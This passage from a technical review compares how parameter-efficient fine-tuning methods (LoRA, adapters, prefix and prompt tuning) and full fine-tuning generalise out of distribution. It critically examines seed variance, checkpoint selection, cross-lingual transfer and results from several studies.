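Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different models. The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. These differences may greatly affect OOD scores even if they barely affect ID scores.

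In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, varying only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who trained only one model per fine-tuning method could therefore easily mistake the effect of the seed for a difference in robustness between the methods.

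Alderete and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts. They ran 15 seeds per method on their BERT-like model. At the learning rates they had fixed in advance, the standard deviation of ID accuracy was 0.4 points for full fine-tuning and 2.0 for LoRA. They also measured how often the models wrongly flagged harmless prompts that looked harmful. Full fine-tuning flagged 27.1% of these on average and LoRA 37.9%, but the standard deviations were 8.8 and 19.6 points.

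The difference between one run of each method would therefore have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{8.8^2+19.6^2}\approx21.5$$

points, about twice the average difference of 10.8. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a comparison with one run each would put the methods in the wrong order about three times in ten. Averaging 15 runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 5.5 points.

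Some of the variation between runs is noise from using a limited number of test examples, and the rest reflects real differences in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two for 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the smaller and larger BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.21, so most of the seeds that seemed better were not. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. More test examples would reduce the noise, but only more training runs help with real differences between runs.

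Awadalla and colleagues included one run of each fine-tuned model in their main survey. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large again with different seeds, its average robustness didn't change much. Averaging over many test sets may partly explain why their results look more stable than those of McCoy and colleagues, who tested one narrow type of sentence.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one that scores best on held-out ID data. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings the same way. This is realistic because developers often have no examples of the data the model will later be used on. But the chosen model's OOD score may be well below the best the method could reach.

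A model might score 85% on ID data and 70% on OOD data after 1,000 training steps, then 88% and 66% after 3,000. Selecting the checkpoint by ID score keeps the later one and loses 4 points of OOD performance. Teney, Oh and Lin (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which better OOD performance required giving up some ID performance. In such cases, selecting models by ID score will necessarily miss the best OOD models. Teney and colleagues suggest that earlier work overlooked this pattern partly because of how models were selected.

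Choosing settings on the OOD test set itself makes the final score too high. In one of their ID experiments, Alderete and colleagues estimated that picking the best of five learning rates by test score could raise the result by 1.03 points through chance alone. This was about as much as tuning the rate appeared to gain, so they switched to separate validation data. A study of OOD performance could do the same by choosing settings on one shifted dataset and reporting results on another, but the results would then no longer apply to developers who have no shifted data.

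### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All of these measures test whether a model gives correct answers on shifted data. OOD detection is the separate ability to recognise that an input is unlike the training data, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a bank trains a model to sort customers' messages by topic. If a customer reports a lost card in unfamiliar slang, the message still has a correct topic, and a robust model will find it. The model should reject a request for a pasta recipe, because no topic would be correct.

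Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, studied out-of-distribution detection. They adapted six models, ranging in size from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J, with full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning. For each parameter-efficient method, they trained a number of parameters equal to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the model's total.

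The researchers used two datasets of user requests. CLINC150 has 150 types of request, plus a separate test set of requests that fit none of them and are fairly easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Banking77 has 77 types of banking request. The researchers trained on some of these types and used the rest as unfamiliar inputs, which are harder to recognise because all the messages are about banking.

To decide whether an input is familiar, they calculated an energy score from the numbers $f_i$ that the model assigns to the possible types:

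$$s(x)=T\ln\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant. With $T=1$ and three types, the numbers $(6,0,0)$ give a score of about 6.0, while $(1,1,1)$ gives about 2.1. If the threshold is 4, the system accepts the first input and rejects the second.

The main results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. The ranges below cover the three parameter budgets.

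| Method | GPT-2 XL, CLINC150 | GPT-2 XL, Banking77 | GPT-J, CLINC150 | GPT-J, Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.33 | 93.23 | 98.41 | 93.73 |
| LoRA | 97.40–97.72 | 93.59–94.58 | 97.79–98.50 | 94.65–95.82 |
| Adapters | 96.94–97.99 | 94.69–95.24 | 96.80–98.50 | 95.37–95.83 |
| Prefix tuning | 97.81–97.88 | 93.34–93.74 | 97.92–98.62 | 93.99–94.93 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that PEFT methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than full fine-tuning when the model is large enough, but the evidence is mixed. On Banking77, every PEFT setting beat full fine-tuning with both GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, so a large model wasn't necessary. On CLINC150, only four of nine PEFT settings beat full fine-tuning with GPT-J. The kind of unfamiliar input seems to matter at least as much as model size.

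The number of tuned parameters made no meaningful difference within a method. Prefix tuning was the least stable. On GPT-Neo, it scored 80.8 to 89.7 on Banking77, compared with 92.5 for full fine-tuning. Most of the other gaps are small, and the results table gives one figure per setting without the spread between runs.

The unfamiliar requests in this study belonged to none of the types the models were trained to recognize, so the study could not test whether the models classify such requests correctly. Even a clear advantage here would therefore not show that PEFT models answer shifted questions better.

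## Early studies that favoured frozen models

In 2021 and 2022, several research groups tested how well frozen models with small add-ons handled unfamiliar topics, datasets and languages. Most reported an advantage over full fine-tuning, beginning with the papers that introduced prefix tuning and prompt tuning.

### Topics missing from training

Each WebNLG example pairs a few facts, such as who manages a football club, with text that states them. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 on nine subject categories and tested it on those and on five new ones, including politicians and athletes. Hu and colleagues later used the same set-up for LoRA and tested adapters on the larger GPT-2. The table gives BLEU scores.

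| Method | Share of parameters tuned | Medium, seen topics | Medium, new topics | Large, seen topics | Large, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 64.2 | 27.7 | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| Top two layers only | 7% | 53.6 | 18.9 | – | – |
| Adapters | 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 | 64.7 | 49.2 |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 | 61.1 | 49.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 | 63.4 | 47.7 |
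| LoRA | 0.1% | 62.1 | 46.7 | 64.0 | 48.4 |

On the medium model, full fine-tuning scored highest on seen topics but lost more than half its score on new ones, where every add-on beat it by at least 17 points. The prefix trailed full fine-tuning by only 1.3 points on seen topics and led by 17.9 on new ones, so weaker learning of the task can't explain its lead on new topics.

Freezing most of the weights did not guarantee good performance on new topics, though. Tuning only the top two layers left about 93% of GPT-2's weights unchanged, yet it gave the lowest score on new topics, 18.9. The smallest adapters scored 45.1 on new topics, even though the two methods scored about the same on seen topics (54.5 for the adapters and 53.6 for the top two layers).

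Li and Liang also report that, on new topics, prefix tuning more often left out facts, while full fine-tuning more often stated false ones. In one example, the input listed Alaa Abdul-Zahra's football clubs and named Amar Osim as the manager of one of them. The fully fine-tuned model wrote that Abdul-Zahra managed the club. The prefix-tuned model named the right manager but omitted another of Abdul-Zahra's clubs. Prefix tuning sometimes produced false statements too. Given facts about a cruise ship owned by the company Costa Crociere, both models invented a Costa Rican owner.

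The prefix's lead on new topics shrank from 17.9 points on GPT-2 Medium to 4.6 on GPT-2 Large, mainly because full fine-tuning gained 15.4 points from the larger model while the prefix gained 2.1. The result for the medium model is therefore a poor guide to how much freezing helps in general. Li and Liang also list an earlier result from a fully fine-tuned T5 of about the same size as GPT-2 Large. It scored 52.8 on new topics, higher than any of the frozen GPT-2 models, so the choice of pretrained model mattered at least as much as the choice of tuning method.

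Full fine-tuning also trained for longer, with ten passes through the WebNLG training data compared with five for prefix tuning and the 3% adapters. The extra training could have made the fully fine-tuned model more specialised in the nine seen categories. But the 0.1% adapters also trained for ten passes, at five times the learning rate, and still scored 45.1 on new topics. The validation data contained only seen categories, so nobody could have chosen the settings to suit the new ones.

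Li and Liang found a much smaller advantage for prefix tuning in summarisation. They split XSUM, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, by topic. When BART was trained on news and tested on sport, it scored 16.74 on ROUGE-2 with prefix tuning and 15.51 with full fine-tuning. When it was trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news such as health and technology, the scores were 16.87 and 16.35. Full fine-tuning had scored 1.34 points higher than prefix tuning on the ordinary XSUM split, so the order of the two methods reversed. The size of the reversal is hard to interpret because the ordinary split used a different training set.

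### From SQuAD to six other datasets

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD, chose checkpoints by SQuAD validation score, and tested them without further training on six other question-answering datasets. The table gives mean F1 and the standard deviation across runs. The last column combines the two standard deviations to give the standard deviation of the difference between single runs.

| Test set | Source | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference | Spread of the difference |
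|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 | 4.7 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical text | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 | 0.5 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 | 0.8 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
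| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 | 2.5 |

The two methods did equally well on SQuAD, so differences on the other datasets can't be due to one of them having learned SQuAD better.

The average difference over the six datasets is

$$\frac{12.5+1.2+0.9+0.4-1.2-1.8}{6}=2.0$$

Without TextbookQA it is

$$\frac{1.2+0.9+0.4-1.2-1.8}{5}=-0.1$$

The average advantage therefore depends entirely on TextbookQA. The gain there is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, but it could reflect something peculiar to that dataset, such as its long passages. The gains on BioASQ and RE are also larger than their spreads, while both losses fall within theirs. Across the five datasets other than TextbookQA, the two methods seem to have done about equally well.

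Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning helps more when the shift is larger, citing the results on textbook and biomedical questions. DROP fits this pattern, since it uses Wikipedia like SQuAD and prompt tuning did worse on it. But prompt tuning also did worse on DuoRC, whose film plots are quite unlike encyclopedia articles. Six datasets are too few to establish a trend, especially without a separate measure of how much each one differs from SQuAD.

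The starting models may also have differed. In their SuperGLUE experiments, Lester and colleagues fully fine-tuned the public version of T5 but trained prompts on a copy that had received extra training on ordinary text. If they did the same for question answering, the extra training could account for some of the difference in results.

They also tested transfer between two paraphrase datasets. In QQP, the model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and in MRPC, whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing.

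| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | MRPC | Accuracy | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 76.3 ± 0.1 |
| QQP | MRPC | F1 | 81.2 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | QQP | Accuracy | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |
| MRPC | QQP | F1 | 70.9 ± 1.2 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

Prompt tuning did about three points better when trained on QQP and tested on MRPC. In the other direction, it was slightly ahead on accuracy and slightly behind on F1.

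### Summaries and conversations

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation* (Xu, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) compared adapters and prefix tuning with full fine-tuning on GPT-style models of three sizes. Its summarisation results agree with those of Li and Liang. After training on XSUM news articles, a model with 1.3 billion weights scored 28.85 on sports articles with prefix tuning, 28.60 with adapters and 27.74 with full fine-tuning. These are ROUGE-L scores, which are higher when a summary has more words in the same order as the reference summary.

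They also tested models trained on XSUM on CNN/Daily Mail, another news summarisation dataset, and both add-ons beat full fine-tuning in all four settings. With 357 million weights and the full training set, the order of the three methods reversed completely:

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (ID) | 33.8 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (OOD) | 14.00 | 16.54 | 17.84 |

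Part of this reversal may come from summary style. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, while those in CNN/Daily Mail usually have several, so a model that learns XSUM's format thoroughly will produce summaries too short for CNN/Daily Mail. Consistent with this, more XSUM training made every method worse there. The score for full fine-tuning of the same model fell from 17.11 with 5,000 training examples to 14.00 with 200,000. The result shows that the add-ons specialised less, but a user who wanted one-sentence summaries of CNN articles might still prefer the fully fine-tuned model.

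The dialogue results were less favourable to frozen models. Xu and colleagues trained models on Wizard of Wikipedia, where a speaker replies using a given piece of knowledge, and tested them on a shifted part of the same dataset and on CMU_DoG, which contains conversations about films. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real replies better.

| Test data | Model size | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix tuning |
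|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 357M | 74,000 | 7.94 | 8.01 | 8.35 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 1.3B | 74,000 | 6.89 | 6.91 | 6.99 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 8.3B | 74,000 | 6.11 | 5.95 | 6.06 |
| CMU_DoG | 357M | 5,000 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| CMU_DoG | 1.3B | 5,000 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| CMU_DoG | 8.3B | 5,000 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| CMU_DoG | 357M | 74,000 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
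| CMU_DoG | 1.3B | 74,000 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| CMU_DoG | 8.3B | 74,000 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 17.8 |

Prefix tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, and adapters did worse in three. Both methods freeze every pretrained weight, so freezing alone evidently doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar conversations. Model size mattered more than the method. Moving from 357 million to 8.3 billion weights improved full fine-tuning on CMU_DoG by almost 10 points with either amount of training data.

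With little training data, adapters may sometimes have done better on OOD data because they had learned the task better, rather than because they were more robust. Xu and colleagues found that adapters also beat full fine-tuning on ID data when the training set was small enough. On XSUM, the crossover came at fewer than 10,000 examples for the model with 1.3 billion weights and at about 50,000 for the one with 8.3 billion. The XSUM results with the full training set are stronger evidence of robustness, because full fine-tuning did better than adapters on ID data but worse on OOD data.

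### From English to other languages

Another test uses a multilingual model, which researchers train on a task in English and then test on the same task in languages for which it has seen no task examples.

He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, did this with the large version of XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. Adapters raised the average score in languages other than English from 73.6 to 75.2 for labelling parts of speech, from 63.3 to 66.0 for finding names, and from 78.6 to 79.4 on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI. In languages outside the Indo-European family, the gains were 3.2, 2.2 and 0.6 points. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both methods but also tuned the adapters' width, which gave adapters more chances to do well.

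Comparing the published averages with and without English gives approximate English scores. On XNLI, full fine-tuning scored about 88.2 in English and adapters about 89.2. Adapters therefore helped about as much in English as in the other languages, so the XNLI result is not evidence of extra robustness. On part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, the two methods have nearly equal estimated English scores, so the gains from adapters in other languages do suggest better transfer.

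Tu, Xiong and Zhou (2022), in *Prompt-Tuning Can Be Much Better Than Fine-Tuning on Cross-lingual Understanding*, compared full fine-tuning of the same model with a method they call prompt tuning. It trains vectors at every layer, so it is prefix tuning in the terms used here. Its average score was higher on all five datasets:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI (sentence implication) | 78.8 | 79.9 |
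| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| UD-POS (parts of speech) | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| XQuAD (question answering) | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| TyDiQA (question answering) | 70.1 | 71.5 |

These gains are consistent but modest. Tu and colleagues also report that prefix tuning narrowed the gap between English and the other languages, by amounts ranging from 0.5 points on XNLI to 3.7 on PAWS-X. The PAWS-X figure is doubtful because the fully fine-tuned model's reported gap of 12.4 points and average of 87.9 over seven languages would put its English score at about 98.5. The gap and the average may come from different runs. In preliminary tests on the smaller multilingual BERT, prefix tuning only matched full fine-tuning across languages and did slightly worse in English.

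### Writing in the wrong language

Generating text in a new language is harder than classifying it, because a model trained only on English answers may start answering everything in English. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a multilingual version of T5, to summarise English how-to articles and then tested it on articles in 17 other languages. They scored the summaries with a version of ROUGE that also works for languages written without spaces between words.

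On a model with 13 billion weights, prompt tuning scored 43.4 in English and full fine-tuning scored 46.7. In Thai, prompt tuning scored 37.4 and full fine-tuning scored 30.1. A language detector's average confidence that the Thai summaries were in Thai was 75.5% for the prompt-tuned model and 16.8% for the fully fine-tuned model.

Prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning in 11 of the 17 languages and worse in six, with an average gain of 0.8 points. It compared best with full fine-tuning in Thai. Vu and colleagues conclude that larger models usually do better with prompt tuning when the new language is very different from English, such as one with a non-Latin script. But prompt tuning scored 8.9 points lower than full fine-tuning in Chinese, 5.2 lower in Hindi and 2.8 lower in Japanese. With the smallest mT5 model, which has 300 million weights, full fine-tuning did better in every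 language except Hindi.

The comparison also favoured prompt tuning in one respect. Before training the prompts, Vu and colleagues trained mT5 for 100,000 extra steps to continue ordinary text in all its languages, whereas full fine-tuning started from the original mT5. The extra training may have helped the prompt-tuned models keep writing in the right language. They also selected checkpoints using validation examples in the target languages, so the scores are higher than a developer without such examples could expect.

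Varying the prompt's length gives a cleaner test of the number of tuned parameters, since the starting model and the method stay the same. On the largest mT5:

| Prompt length | English score | Thai score | Confidence that Thai summaries were in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 37.8 | 36.4 | 99.3% |
| 10 vectors | 41.2 | 41.2 | 91.3% |
| 100 vectors | 43.4 | 37.4 | 75.5% |
| 1,000 vectors | 40.8 | 37.8 | 81.7% |

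Lengthening the prompt from 10 to 100 vectors improved English summaries and made Thai ones worse. A longer prompt can therefore reduce OOD performance even when every pretrained weight stays frozen. The pattern did not continue at 1,000 vectors, where English summaries were worse than at 100 and Thai ones were about the same.

On tasks that don't require generating text, Vu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning typically did better across languages. On PAWS-X with the largest model, prompt tuning scored 96.8 in English and full fine-tuning 96.4, but full fine-tuning led by an average of 1.2 points in the other six languages. Tu and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset with prefix tuning and XLM-R. On named-entity recognition, prompt tuning led by only about 0.4 points on average over 39 languages other than English, ranging from 11.5 points behind in Persian to 13.8 points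 ahead in Kazakh.

### How far the evidence goes

These studies support the claim that some methods that freeze the pretrained weights generalise better than full fine-tuning on some new topics, datasets and languages. The evidence comes from several groups and model families, so the advantage probably isn't an accident of one experiment. The studies don't establish how large the advantage usually is or whether it extends to other kinds of shift. For example, none of them trained a model on ordinary text and then tested it on text edited to mislead it.

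The effect of model size is also unclear. Prefix tuning's lead on new WebNLG topics was smaller with a larger GPT-2. In the multilingual summarisation study, prompt tuning was ahead on average in languages other than English only with the three largest of the five models. Each study covered only one or a few pretrained models, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between models. Awadalla and colleagues later compared far more models.

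Some of the smaller differences may be noise. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) reports that prefix tuning was highly unstable between runs, and criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and a flawed evaluation procedure. Lester and colleagues reported the spread across runs for their transfer tests, as did Vu and colleagues. Li and Liang did not report it for their WebNLG results, nor did Xu and colleagues for their transfer results. The 18-point gap on new WebNLG topics is unlikely to vanish with more runs, but the difference between perplexities of 6.89 and 6.91 is too small to support any conclusion.

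Newer reviews still rely on the early results. In April 2026, Ostermann and colleagues rated adaptation methods on eight criteria and gave soft prompts a plus for generalization, meaning that the literature commonly demonstrates it. Their table of evidence cites only the 2021 paper by Lester and colleagues for this rating, while their main text also cites Li and Liang. Full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA also received a plus, so soft prompts don't rank above them on this criterion. But Ostermann and colleagues do say that soft prompts are more robust to domain transfer than full fine-tuning, based on Lester and colleagues' six question-answering datasets and two paraphrase tests.

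## Larger and better-controlled comparisons

The early studies compared a few methods on one or a few pretrained models. Researchers have since tested many more models at once and controlled the training conditions more carefully, but neither change has revealed a general robustness advantage from freezing the pretrained weights.

### A survey of over 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights, on SQuAD and 15 other question sets. The passages in the other sets include news articles, Reddit posts, film plots and medical articles. Before testing, they adapted the models with SQuAD's training questions, except for the zero-shot models, which were given no examples.

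The PEFT methods in the survey were LoRA, prefix tuning and two kinds of adapter. Some models had a new output layer that marked where the answer began and ended. Others used prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the task is phrased in ordinary words and the model writes out the answer. Despite its name, this method is unrelated to soft prompts and normally trains all the weights. Awadalla and colleagues tried PEFT with both kinds of output.

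In both cases, PEFT models did about as well on the other 15 sets as fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, so their effective robustness was close to zero. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness, made no noticeable difference, and neither did the model's architecture. Model size was not strongly correlated with robustness.

Zero-shot models, models using in-context learning, and models given prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples did better on the shifted sets than their SQuAD scores predicted. They aren't necessarily the best choice for unfamiliar questions, because the best fully fine-tuned model scored about the same on the shifted sets as the best in-context learning model, and over 10 points higher on SQuAD.

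The in-context learning results may understate what those models could do, because Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens for these models. TextbookQA's passages are much longer than SQuAD's, so the cut probably lowered the models' scores more on some of the shifted sets than on SQuAD.

Adapters and prefix tuning keep the pretrained weights frozen, as zero-shot use and in-context learning do, but they showed no extra robustness. Frozen weights therefore can't fully explain why the zero-shot and in-context models were more robust. A more likely explanation is that these models saw at most four SQuAD examples, so they had little chance to learn the dataset's peculiarities.

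### Could the survey have missed a benefit?

The survey seems to contradict Lester and colleagues, who found that prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on TextbookQA. But the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. All six of the shifted datasets that Lester and colleagues used are among the survey's 15. Suppose that prompt tuning kept its average gain of 2.0 points on those six and made no difference on the other nine. Its average gain over all 15 would be

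$$\frac{6\times2.0}{15}=0.8$$

points. On a plot of hundreds of models, 0.8 points would be easy to miss. Awadalla and colleagues judged the PEFT methods by where they fell on such a plot and did not estimate an average difference for each one. They did also plot the datasets separately, and they don't list TextbookQA among the exceptions to the overall pattern. This is weak evidence against a gain as large as 12.5 points for the methods they tested.

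Prompt tuning was not one of those methods, but *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (2023) includes it in OOD tests on tasks that involve analysing arguments. LoRA at rank 4 performed as well as full fine-tuning, although its results varied more with the random seed and the data split. Prompt tuning did worse than LoRA on most tasks. However, the main comparison appears to use a model with only 86 million weights, and prompt tuning does badly on small models even with ID data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the 11-billion-weight T5 that Lester and colleagues used.

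The survey's training settings weren't ideal for PEFT. Awadalla and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every PEFT method but tuned it for some of the fully fine-tuned models. Effective robustness should partly correct for this, because a poor learning rate usually lowers ID and OOD scores together.

Most models in the survey also had only one training run. The repeated runs of RoBERTa-large are reassuring about full fine-tuning, but they didn't cover PEFT.

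### More training examples, less robustness

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, GPT models with prompt-based fine-tuning did better on SQuAD, but their effective robustness fell. Since the method stayed the same, the amount of training data alone can change the result of a robustness comparison.

Training on few examples was not enough to make a model robust. Among models that were given a new output layer instead of a prompt in ordinary words, those trained on few examples followed roughly the same trend as those trained on all of SQuAD. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the model's pretrained output layer, which may help the model keep some of its zero-shot robustness.

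Liu and colleagues found that this benefit disappears with fairly little training data. They compared prompt-based fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the smaller BERT, using film reviews from IMDb and sentence pairs from MNLI. With few examples, prompt-based fine-tuning gave higher average OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. The advantage shrank as they added data and was essentially gone at about 130 examples for the reviews and 1,000 for the sentence pairs. It never appeared on SNLI, one of the shifted datasets.

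In the same study, zero-shot models did no better than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. But in the question-answering survey, zero-shot models were among the most robust. The two studies used different tasks and different models, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues' other results varied just as much between tasks. Larger BERT models were more robust on average when trained on IMDb, but not when trained on MNLI or SQuAD. Larger models were less robust when trained on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested on IMDb's paragraph-length reviews. They did better on the single sentences but no better on the longer reviews. Pretraining on more text improved average robustness for reviews and sentence pairs but not for question answering, although it helped on the biomedical questions in BioASQ.

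Although Liu and colleagues did not test PEFT, their results suggest that PEFT studies should use training sets of several sizes, because an advantage at 500 examples might disappear at 50,000.

### When the trend isn't a straight line

The relationship between ID and OOD scores isn't always linear. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. They plotted ID against OOD scores while varying model size, training steps, amount of training data and number of trainable parameters.

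For sentiment analysis and for finding names in text, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores. For question answering, OOD scores rose faster above a certain SQuAD score. Awadalla and colleagues saw a similar change on DROP at a SQuAD score of about 70. As models improved on MNLI, they first got worse and then got better on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models.

When MNLI and ANLI scores have a V-shaped relationship, the result of comparing two tuning methods depends on how well each has learned the task. An adapter that scores a little lower than full fine-tuning on MNLI could score higher on ANLI if both are on the falling side of the V, and lower if both are on the rising side. In either case, both models lie on the same curve, so neither is more robust. A straight line fitted to all the points would wrongly suggest that they differ in robustness.

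The choice of OOD test sets matters at least as much. Yuan and colleagues fully fine-tuned a T5 model on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but only 47.4% on DynaSent, which contains sentences chosen or written to be difficult. A researcher who tested only on IMDb would conclude that the shift did no harm.

Yuan and colleagues report that in-context learning with large language models did better on OOD data than fine-tuning smaller models, while fine-tuning did better on ID data when there was enough of it. This agrees with the question-answering survey, but the comparison may favour the large models. When choosing OOD datasets for BOSS, they prioritised those on which a fine-tuned model's score dropped the most (the model was T5 for four of the five tasks), which tends to make fine-tuned models look worse.

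### Flawed evidence that PEFT matches full fine-tuning

Every measure of robustness other than the raw OOD score also uses the ID score, so errors in ID scores matter. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that a common way of measuring ID performance had overstated PEFT's performance. Several earlier studies had used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to report the final score. This inflates the results of methods whose scores fluctuate, because training stops at a point where the score happens to be high.

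To measure the effect, they split the validation examples for RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence implies another, into two halves. They reported accuracy on the second half and compared choosing the checkpoint on the first half with choosing it on the second, as the flawed procedure does. Choosing on the second half raised the average accuracy of prefix tuning over 20 runs from 57.8% to 67.2%. LoRA rose from 75.1% to 77.7% and adapters from 76.6% to 78.4%, while full fine-tuning barely changed, from 79.3% to 79.6%.

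Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 12 datasets with separate validation and test data, using the smaller RoBERTa model and 10 to 20 runs each. The table gives average scores on in-distribution data.

| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
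| Over 10,000 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

Adapters and LoRA were ahead only on the smallest datasets, where full fine-tuning sometimes hardly learned the task. On COPA, where the model chooses between two answers, full fine-tuning averaged 54.7%, which is little better than guessing. Prefix tuning trailed at every size. Its best runs were often competitive with full fine-tuning's best, so reporting only the best runs would have made it look much better.

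In a test on COPA, tuning more parameters with the same method made results less stable. Training for more steps generally made results more stable, which helps explain why scores varied most on small datasets.

Chen and colleagues name Lester and colleagues among those who used the flawed procedure. But this can't explain the TextbookQA result, because Lester and colleagues chose checkpoints by their SQuAD scores, without using the textbook questions. SQuAD also has over 10,000 validation questions, so a checkpoint is much less likely to score well by chance than on RTE.

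### A matched test of LoRA and full fine-tuning

In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues ran one of the most carefully controlled comparisons, training models to label a user's prompt to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They started with two models from the Ettin family, which have 400 million weights each and the same pretraining data. One is an encoder, which can use the text on both sides of each token, as BERT does. The other is a decoder, which predicts the next token, as GPT does.

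Every model trained for one epoch on the same 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. LoRA, applied to both the attention and feed-forward matrices, tuned 8.1 million parameters, while full fine-tuning tuned all 396 million. Most combinations of model and method used 15 random seeds. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

Before training any models, Alderete and colleagues decided to count the two methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 points of zero. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study has too few runs.

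With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% on the encoder and LoRA scored 82.6%. The difference was 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but its lead could have been larger or smaller than 2 points. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.75 points with a new output layer and by 2.65 points when the model wrote "safe" or "unsafe" as text.

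### The learning rate

Alderete and colleagues next trained the encoder at six learning rates per method, with five seeds each, and scored it on separate validation prompts. The rates in the table are multiples of the original rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

| Multiple of the original rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
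| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

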